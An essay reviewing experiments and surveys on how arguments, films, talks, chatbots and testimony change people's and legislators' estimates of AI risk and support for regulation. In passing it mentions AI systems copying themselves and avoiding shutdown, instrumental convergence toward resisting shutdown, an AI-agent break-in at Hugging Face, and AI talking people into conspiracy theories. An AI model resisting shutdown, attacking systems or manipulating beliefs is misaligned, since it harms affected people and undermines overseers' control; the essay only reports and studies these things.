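Even people who agree on all the facts can give very different estimates of AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably answer 1/6. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI likewise comes more from ignorance than from randomness. A sceptic who says 1% may be counting only the dangers he has seen evidence for, while someone more worried also counts those that nobody has ruled out.

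A correction that makes a parent less likely to believe that vaccines cause autism makes the parent's beliefs more accurate. An experiment on AI risk can show that an argument persuaded someone to raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 10%, but nobody knows whether the new estimate is closer to the truth.

### Short arguments and their counterarguments

In 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, tested short arguments that AI is risky on about 570 Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes the work as "small and scrappy". It consisted of four polls, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the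 chance again.

In the first poll, the arguments seemed to backfire. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 80 polls. But each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and when the researchers removed these in later polls, estimates rose slightly on average. In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

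People in the first poll read a case for worrying and then a case against it, and they moved towards the second, perhaps because it came last. The fall was therefore probably not a backfire in the sense of people resisting a message. One reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to test whether people simply follow whatever they have just read. The researchers did not randomly assign people within a single poll to see the counterarguments or not, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

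The small rise in the largest poll could be noise. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, in both directions, than people who chose a range with a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider. The button group also gave lower estimates from the start.

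One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute a lot to making music, was deliberately weak. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising estimates. Campaigners who ask people how convincing they find an argument may therefore learn little about whether it changes their minds.

Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or things moving too fast, raised risk estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival raised them less. The largest poll had only about 45 people per argument, so this ranking is not reliable enough to plan a campaign around.

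AI Impacts did not report whether people with low estimates reacted differently from others. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median 11%, so most participants were not AI-risk sceptics by this measure. The group published its data, so another researcher could analyse the people with the lowest estimates separately, though some of their estimates would rise anyway through regression to the mean.

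### Telling people what experts think

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised the researchers because campaigners use it so often. Participants read that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, with 5% as an example, but more than half of them had started above that. One reader noticed that this likely explains the result. Someone who says 24% and then learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower her estimate, so a lower estimate may show that she understood the message.

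The same figure should have the opposite effect on a real sceptic, because someone who puts the chance at 0.1% would learn that the typical researcher puts it fifty times higher. To test this, an experimenter could ask people for their estimates, show a random half of them the survey result, and then ask everyone again to see whether high and low estimates both moved further towards 5% in the half that saw it. If the results were averaged across everyone, as campaigners usually do, the rises and falls could cancel out and make the message look useless.

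According to the *gateway belief model*, people who are told that scientists agree come to believe in that agreement, then adjust their own beliefs, and finally change what they support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tested this model in two preregistered experiments. The messages were about AI's benefits and were meant to win support for AI research rather than to warn people. They raised support indirectly, by making people think that scientists agreed, which made their beliefs more favourable and gave them more hope.

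The message affected support indirectly, through changed beliefs and hope. Changed beliefs played a larger part among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and hope played a larger part among those who did not. This is encouraging for anyone who writes to a distrustful audience, but an indirect effect is weaker evidence than an overall rise in support.

A campaigner who wants to use this method for AI risk needs a consensus to report, and on many questions there is none. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three whose potential harm between 2025 and 2030 concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). It would therefore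 be false to say that experts agree on any one of the 24 as the main danger, though many may also worry about risks outside their top three.

### Films, talks and chatbots

Longer and livelier presentations seem to raise concern more than a paragraph does. In research from 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such dangers, showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video about AI. One was a CNN report in which Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

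The Observatory surveyed participants before and after they saw the films and articles but had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise the films and articles caused. Its separate count of people whose awareness increased could not reveal a backfire either, because it grouped people whose estimates fell with those whose estimates did not change. More than 90% of the people the Observatory had asked to name three likely causes of extinction did not mention AI. Many participants may therefore have had no firm view on AI risk, unlike someone who has considered the danger and rejected it.

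The same problem is more serious for a talk, because people choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

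| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the views of newcomers, which is plausible because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. Kestin and Soares also suggest that the self-described experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be due to chance.

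The newcomers were not sceptics, since people at every level of familiarity arrived with similar estimates, and the group median was in the 40% to 60% range. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with that statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. A book title about everyone dying attracts people who are ready to consider the idea, and sceptics who find it ridiculous would probably stay at home.

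The survey had other weaknesses. Everyone heard the talk, so there was no comparison group. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Those who stayed answered immediately after listening to Soares, who then helped write up the results. The answers were anonymous, but people could still have felt some pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when listeners who had just heard something new might underestimate how much they had already known.

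*We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a 2025 forum post, presents a chatbot that tries to convince users that AI threatens human survival and asks them to rate how much it changed their minds. Its maker acknowledges that people who leave a rating may not be typical of those who use it. The ratings also reflect a mixture of persuasion and approval. Some users gave it 0 out of 10 because they already agreed, and a couple of AI safety researchers rated it favourably although they presumably had not changed their minds.

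A critic who commented on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* called the chatbot a "lying propaganda bot". Yet when someone asked it how many machine-learning experts see more than a 50% chance of doom, it replied that no representative survey shows a majority holding that view, and that most surveys give much lower medians. The answer was accurate and might well reassure a worried user. It is unclear whether the chatbot would mention this to someone who did not ask.

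Researchers could measure such a chatbot's effect on sceptics by randomly assigning some of them to chat about an unrelated topic instead, as Costello and colleagues did in their experiments on conspiracy theories. They should also test a chatbot that argues the danger is exaggerated. If both versions work equally well, sceptics are responding to skilful argument in general. A large effect would not prove that the arguments were good, because Costello and colleagues have shown that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

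### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

Sceptics may need more than a paragraph or an evening of argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, had 11 people who doubted the danger of AI and 11 who were worried about it argue for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which each side has to state the other's case fairly and say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

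Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved them.

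The sceptics first read essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also questioned specialists in AI risk from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government agency. The two groups debated each other on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The institute paid them for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

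The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is so strict that a disaster killing 99% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
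|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

A sixth sceptic also raised their estimate, but only to correct a typo in the first one. The worried group moved further in percentage points, though not always because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. In relative terms, both medians moved by about a fifth, so the worried group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the participants would have changed their estimates if they had only read the news for two months.

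The strict definition explains some but not most of the disagreement. When the researchers asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1% and the worried group's rose to 32%.

### Whether the sceptics had misunderstood

Some people who read about the 2022 tournament thought the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The later project tested this by asking participants at the end to list the best arguments for each side. The researchers then compared each group's summary of its opponents' arguments with what the opponents had written themselves.

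Each group's list of the other side's arguments mostly matched that side's own list. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The worried participants gave all three reasons when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics could explain the worried participants' arguments that progress had been faster than expected, that nobody knew how to make powerful AI reliably do what people want, and that competition tempts companies to cut corners. They also understood *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources.

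After 80 hours of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk had risen by only 0.02 percentage points. If their doubt had been mainly ignorance, it should have fallen noticeably. Some misunderstanding may have remained, since a person can summarise an argument without appreciating why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

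The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried participants gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or widespread misery. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

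The two groups' disagreement reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the fact that many other species died out after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a factual error that a correction could fix.

Many of the sceptics did not think the danger was negligible. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

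These sceptics were unusual, however, because they made forecasts carefully, enjoyed argument and agreed to spend weeks on it. They had also kept their low estimates through the 2022 tournament, in which the organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. The institute had in effect selected people who had already heard the arguments and not been persuaded. The result is strong evidence that some informed people remain sceptical, but it gives little indication of how arguments would affect someone who thinks that AI does nothing without an instruction because he has never heard otherwise.

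### What the sceptics said would change their minds

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. One was about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows median answers, with each group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if the event happens and if it does not.

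| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event, according to sceptics | Sceptics' estimate: if it happens / if not | Worried participants' estimate: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% | 28% / 17% |
| People expect the development of technology that could cause human extinction | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 25% / 25% |
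| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32% |
| AI reaches a milestone in coding | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% |

The sceptics would take most notice of real demonstrations of danger and of people whose judgement they trusted. Impressive coding by AI would not affect them, because they already expected it and did not think it brought extinction closer. Campaigners probably won't persuade such sceptics with more charts of AI progress.

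Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the METR question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant, on average. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

estimate now = P(event) × estimate if it happens + (1 − P(event)) × estimate if it does not

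A firm sceptic who reasons well must expect most new evidence to leave her a sceptic, because her current estimate of the risk must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later. For example, she might put the risk at 1% and think some alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if not, it will fall to 0.41%. The average is 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%, which is 1%. By the same rule, someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

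A sceptic can still change her mind when something unlikely happens. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 gave these sceptics the real demonstration of harmful behaviour they had asked for. It does not clearly resolve the METR question, because agents can attack a company without being able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute could ask the same 11 people the original question again to learn whether they change their forecasts as they said they would.

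### Experts who know little about AI safety

The idea that doubt comes from ignorance has some support among AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, 42% that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about, and 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Yet 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have thought both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

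Experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other experts.

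Field suggests that doubt about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. People may also pick up both the vocabulary of AI risk and the worry from friends or colleagues, without being persuaded by any particular argument.

The ten or so professional safety researchers in the sample could explain much of the pattern. They need to know these terms for their work, and they disagreed that the risks are overstated much more strongly than academics or engineers did. Most of them came from the fellowship that supported Field's study. The correlation was also weak, at −0.23, so knowledge of instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how overstated experts thought the risks were.

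Field's survey included a better test of whether information persuades people. He randomly assigned the experts to read one of four short texts: a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; or a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. The experts rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

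Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the dramatic account did no better than the others. Russell's text was rated the most plausible and convincing. Some experts were scathing about the texts. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." The superforecasters had made the same complaint, so a campaigner who writes for technical sceptics should probably present documented incidents before scenarios.

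This experiment was too small to show that reading has no effect. Only 87 experts got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Even if their first and second answers correlated at 0.7, an effect would have had to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations for a comparison of two texts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A few minutes with one text also provides little information compared with years of familiarity.

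A university could run a stronger test. If more machine-learning students apply for a course on AI safety than the course can take, the university could assign places by lottery and survey all the applicants before the draw and again a year later. It could then compare the doubters who got a place with those who did not, though applicants will be more curious than the average sceptic.

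## Messages to legislators and officials

A message about AI risk can change a legislator's belief or her vote without changing the other. A state senator who decides that AI is dangerous has more to consider before saying so than a private citizen does. Her party may have promised to keep regulation light, a company planning a data centre in her district may object, and her voters may care more about rents. She might stay worried and still vote against a safety bill, or she might think the danger is exaggerated and vote for the bill because her constituents want it.

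A legislator may never see the message, because staff sort her mail and lobbyists compete for her time. Senninger and Seeberg's *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* lists four kinds of information that may get a politician's attention: public concern, the attention of rival parties, news stories and statistics. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that American state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians when they choose priorities, and that politically engaged partisans at home influence them more strongly.

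### Getting a legislator to click

The best-known experiment on legislators and AI policy dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, all with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics.

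The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The difference between stories and expert information is too small to favour either. Each approach went to about 2,400 offices. If 3% of offices engaged with the control emails, that would be about 73 offices, compared with 98 for the stories and 93 for the expert information.

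A click shows interest, not agreement. A legislator who thinks the worry about AI is hysterical might open the story to see what the other side is saying, and an aide might register for the webinar because his boss sits on the technology committee. A story or a fact sheet may also just be more tempting to click than a think tank's website. Campaigners can learn from the experiment how to get attention, but not whether that attention will change anyone's mind.

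The results also provide little evidence about sceptics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that emails about ethical and economic issues engaged legislators equally well regardless of party, but this compares two topics, not stories with expert information. Legislators in states without AI laws engaged more than others with both stories and expert information, which is encouraging for anyone writing to legislators new to the subject. But a state may lack AI laws because its legislators haven't thought about the subject, not because they doubt the danger.

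Emails about AI are no longer new to legislators, so a repeat of the 2021 experiment might find smaller effects today. Legislators in states with AI laws were already less responsive in 2021. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 191 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than five times the number in 2022.

Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five later randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use. Across the trials, engagement generally rose when senders told their own story. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. If the same holds for AI, a mother who writes about her son will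 get more attention than a campaigner who writes about him on her behalf.

Many legislators never see a story sent by email because they don't open the message. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* reports that researchers sent five science emails to about 3,000 state legislators in the summer of 2020, and 46% of them opened none. Legislators who find a subject silly are probably less likely to open emails about it.

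### A story that put legislators off

In one experiment, a story seems to have backfired with legislators. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 623 state legislators in late 2019 about public spending on childcare. One randomly chosen group read about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who could not find good, affordable childcare. Another group read the same case for state support as a plain argument, a third read the argument and a shorter story, and the control group read nothing.

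The table shows the full story's effects on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers had expected the opposite sign in every row.

| Outcome | Story compared with no message | Story compared with plain argument |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36 (significant) | −0.24 |
| Beliefs in favour of them | −0.30 | −0.37 (significant) |
| Beliefs against them | +0.42 (significant) | +0.49 (significant) |

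The intention measure in the second row combines how likely the legislators were to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a brief, all of which are close to a legislator's real work.

The drop in intention is about 0.23 standard deviations, just above the roughly 0.22 needed for statistical significance with about 156 legislators per group. If the drop is real, this estimate probably exaggerates it. The researchers could also screen out hasty readers only in the groups that had a message to read. The four outcomes all point the same way, but they are not independent evidence because the same legislators answered related questions.

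Evidence that the story affected sceptics differently is mixed. The story lowered favourable beliefs by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, a statistically significant difference. The researchers detected no difference between the parties in its effect on support, intention or unfavourable beliefs. Party mattered far more than any message. Republicans supported the policies about 3 points less than Democrats, a gap eleven times as large as the story's estimated effect on support.

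The same story worked on the general public in a separate experiment that the same team ran within a few weeks of this one. Among the people least likely to support the policies, it was more persuasive than the plain argument. So a campaigner can't assume that a story that persuades sceptical voters will also persuade sceptical legislators. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare and had voting records to consider, and that talk of equity may sound partisan in a legislature, but they did not test these explanations. It may also matter that legislators, unlike voters, have to consider what it would cost to help every family like Alisha's.

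Childcare subsidies need public money and had divided the parties for years. Rules for AI companies cost the state less and are a newer subject, so a story about AI might work better than one about childcare. That advantage will shrink if AI becomes a partisan issue.

### Whether politicians accept unwelcome evidence

Some research suggests that politicians resist evidence as other people do. The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* summarises randomised experiments by Baekgaard and colleagues with 954 Danish politicians. According to PoliSciData, more information made the politicians rely more on their existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected them to resist contrary evidence but give in as it accumulated. For instance, a councillor who favours private schools might misread figures showing that parents are happier with a public one, and might be more likely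 to misread five sets of figures than one.

Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports largely the same results for ordinary voters as for politicians. Christensen and Moynihan add that people can also accept the content of evidence but play down its importance. These findings do not amount to a backfire effect.

American studies give more reason for hope. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether local and state policymakers change their positions when given expert evidence. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, re-examined Lee's study and found it almost perfectly replicable. They report that politicians of both parties updated their beliefs in whichever direction the evidence pointed. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment in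 which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials across the United States.

The Danish and American results are compatible, because someone can read evidence with a bias and still shift their view somewhat towards it. Together they give little reason to fear that evidence will harden officials' views, and some reason to expect it to have less effect on officials whose views it contradicts.

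*More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of government officials and the public. Officials were consistently better informed, but their beliefs were just as divided by party as the public's. A campaigner will therefore find fewer errors to correct among officials, and the remaining errors may be ones that suit a party.

Few researchers have tested messages on decisions about real bills. Adam Zelizer did so in a Southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. As he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met with about 75 legislators to brief each on four of the bills, chosen at random. He could then compare a legislator's positions on those four bills with positions on the other 12.

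Zelizer's research suggests that legislators take cues from colleagues who know a subject. If so, a campaigner may reach a sceptical legislator best through a trusted colleague in the legislator's own party. Cue-taking would also mean that his comparison of briefed and unbriefed legislators probably understates the value of a briefing, since some of the unbriefed will have got the information from colleagues. But Zelizer had the backing of a caucus, and a stranger from an AI safety group would have to earn the same trust.

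### What officials thought about regulating AI

Local officials in the United States became much more supportive of AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships about six months before ChatGPT's release, and 504 about six months after it. The table shows how many agreed that the government should regulate AI.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
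|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The Republicans' increase looks much larger than the Democrats', but the difference was not statistically significant, and Democrats had less room to rise. The two samples contained different people, so nobody knows how many individuals changed their minds. A shift in the make-up of the samples probably doesn't explain the increases, though, because the second sample contained slightly more Republicans.

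Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' predictions about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, war or anything else, nor in their support for specific policies such as a tax on robots. Officials seem to have moved towards regulation without becoming more pessimistic. Each official answered only some of the questions about effects, which makes small changes hard to detect, but doubt about the danger was evidently not the only thing keeping Republicans from supporting regulation in 2022. Perhaps regulating AI came to seem normal for a government once many people were discussing it.

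Many officials would also have welcomed information. Across both years, 54% said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

Among state legislators, concern about AI was also more common than support for regulating it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Of these, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than easy to address. But only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 67% of Democrats.

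A Republican who already worries about AI but dislikes formal regulation may respond more to a revised bill or different advocates than to another warning. Jacobson and colleagues compare two bills in Colorado.

| | AI in insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who testified | Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups | Six academics, among others |
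| Opponents who testified | Mostly insurance associations and agents | Two witnesses, including one from the security industry |
| Vote | Along party lines | Some Republicans in favour |

Some of the Republicans who had loudly opposed the insurance bill supported the rules on facial recognition a year later. The academics may have helped, since in the survey both parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific questions. But the second bill also dealt with police and schools instead of a large private industry, and its supporters raised several problems besides racial discrimination, so comparing the two bills can't show which difference won the votes.

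### Parents' testimony and the chatbot laws

Parents of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, the two teenagers whose deaths made news, told their stories to lawmakers themselves. New laws and bills followed, but the testimony may not have caused them.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduces Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, later campaigns for it. |
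| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI. |
| Second week of September 2025 | California's legislature gives the bill its final approval. |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia, Raine's father Matthew and another mother testify to a subcommittee of the United States Senate. |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs Padilla's bill and vetoes a stricter one on children's chatbots. |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors. |
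| 1 January 2026 | Padilla's law takes effect. |

Matthew Raine's testimony in Washington cannot have affected the votes in California, because the legislature had already finished voting. Garcia's campaign and the news of the Raines' lawsuit came early enough to affect them. But Padilla had introduced his bill months before the lawsuit, and nobody can say how many votes the bill would have received if the Raines had not sued.

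This case also offers no clear example of a sceptic who changed their mind. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, so the parents were speaking to senators who already wanted rules. Newsom signed one bill and vetoed the other, which he feared could end up barring minors from chatbots altogether. Some child-safety groups dropped their support for Padilla's bill after amendments weakened it. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers on the day of the Senate hearing, but it was also facing a lawsuit.

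The deaths made the news, worried parents who vote, and gave both parties a popular cause. These are three of the four items on Senninger and Seeberg's list, and any of them could have led a legislator to support a bill without hearing a parent speak. To isolate the effect of testimony on doubters, researchers could first ask legislators for their views on AI risk, then randomly send some a recording of the testimony and others a written summary of the same facts, and compare how many doubters in each group sponsor the bill.

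Critics object that laws passed in response to tragedies are narrow or hasty. Padilla's law requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems, yet a legislator who voted for it may feel that she has dealt with AI. Newsom's veto illustrates the worry that a hasty rule, written in horror at one use of a product, could also prevent harmless uses.

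Narrow laws can also protect the practice they were meant to restrict. In 2019 Illinois required employers that used AI to assess video interviews to tell job applicants and get their consent. According to Jacobson and colleagues, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, argued that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while helping employers justify using the software.

A common argument for modest laws is that they make later ones easier to pass. Illinois's 2019 law passed with support from both parties. In 2021 the state returned to the subject, requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the requirement as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but this time a small group of Republicans voted against it.
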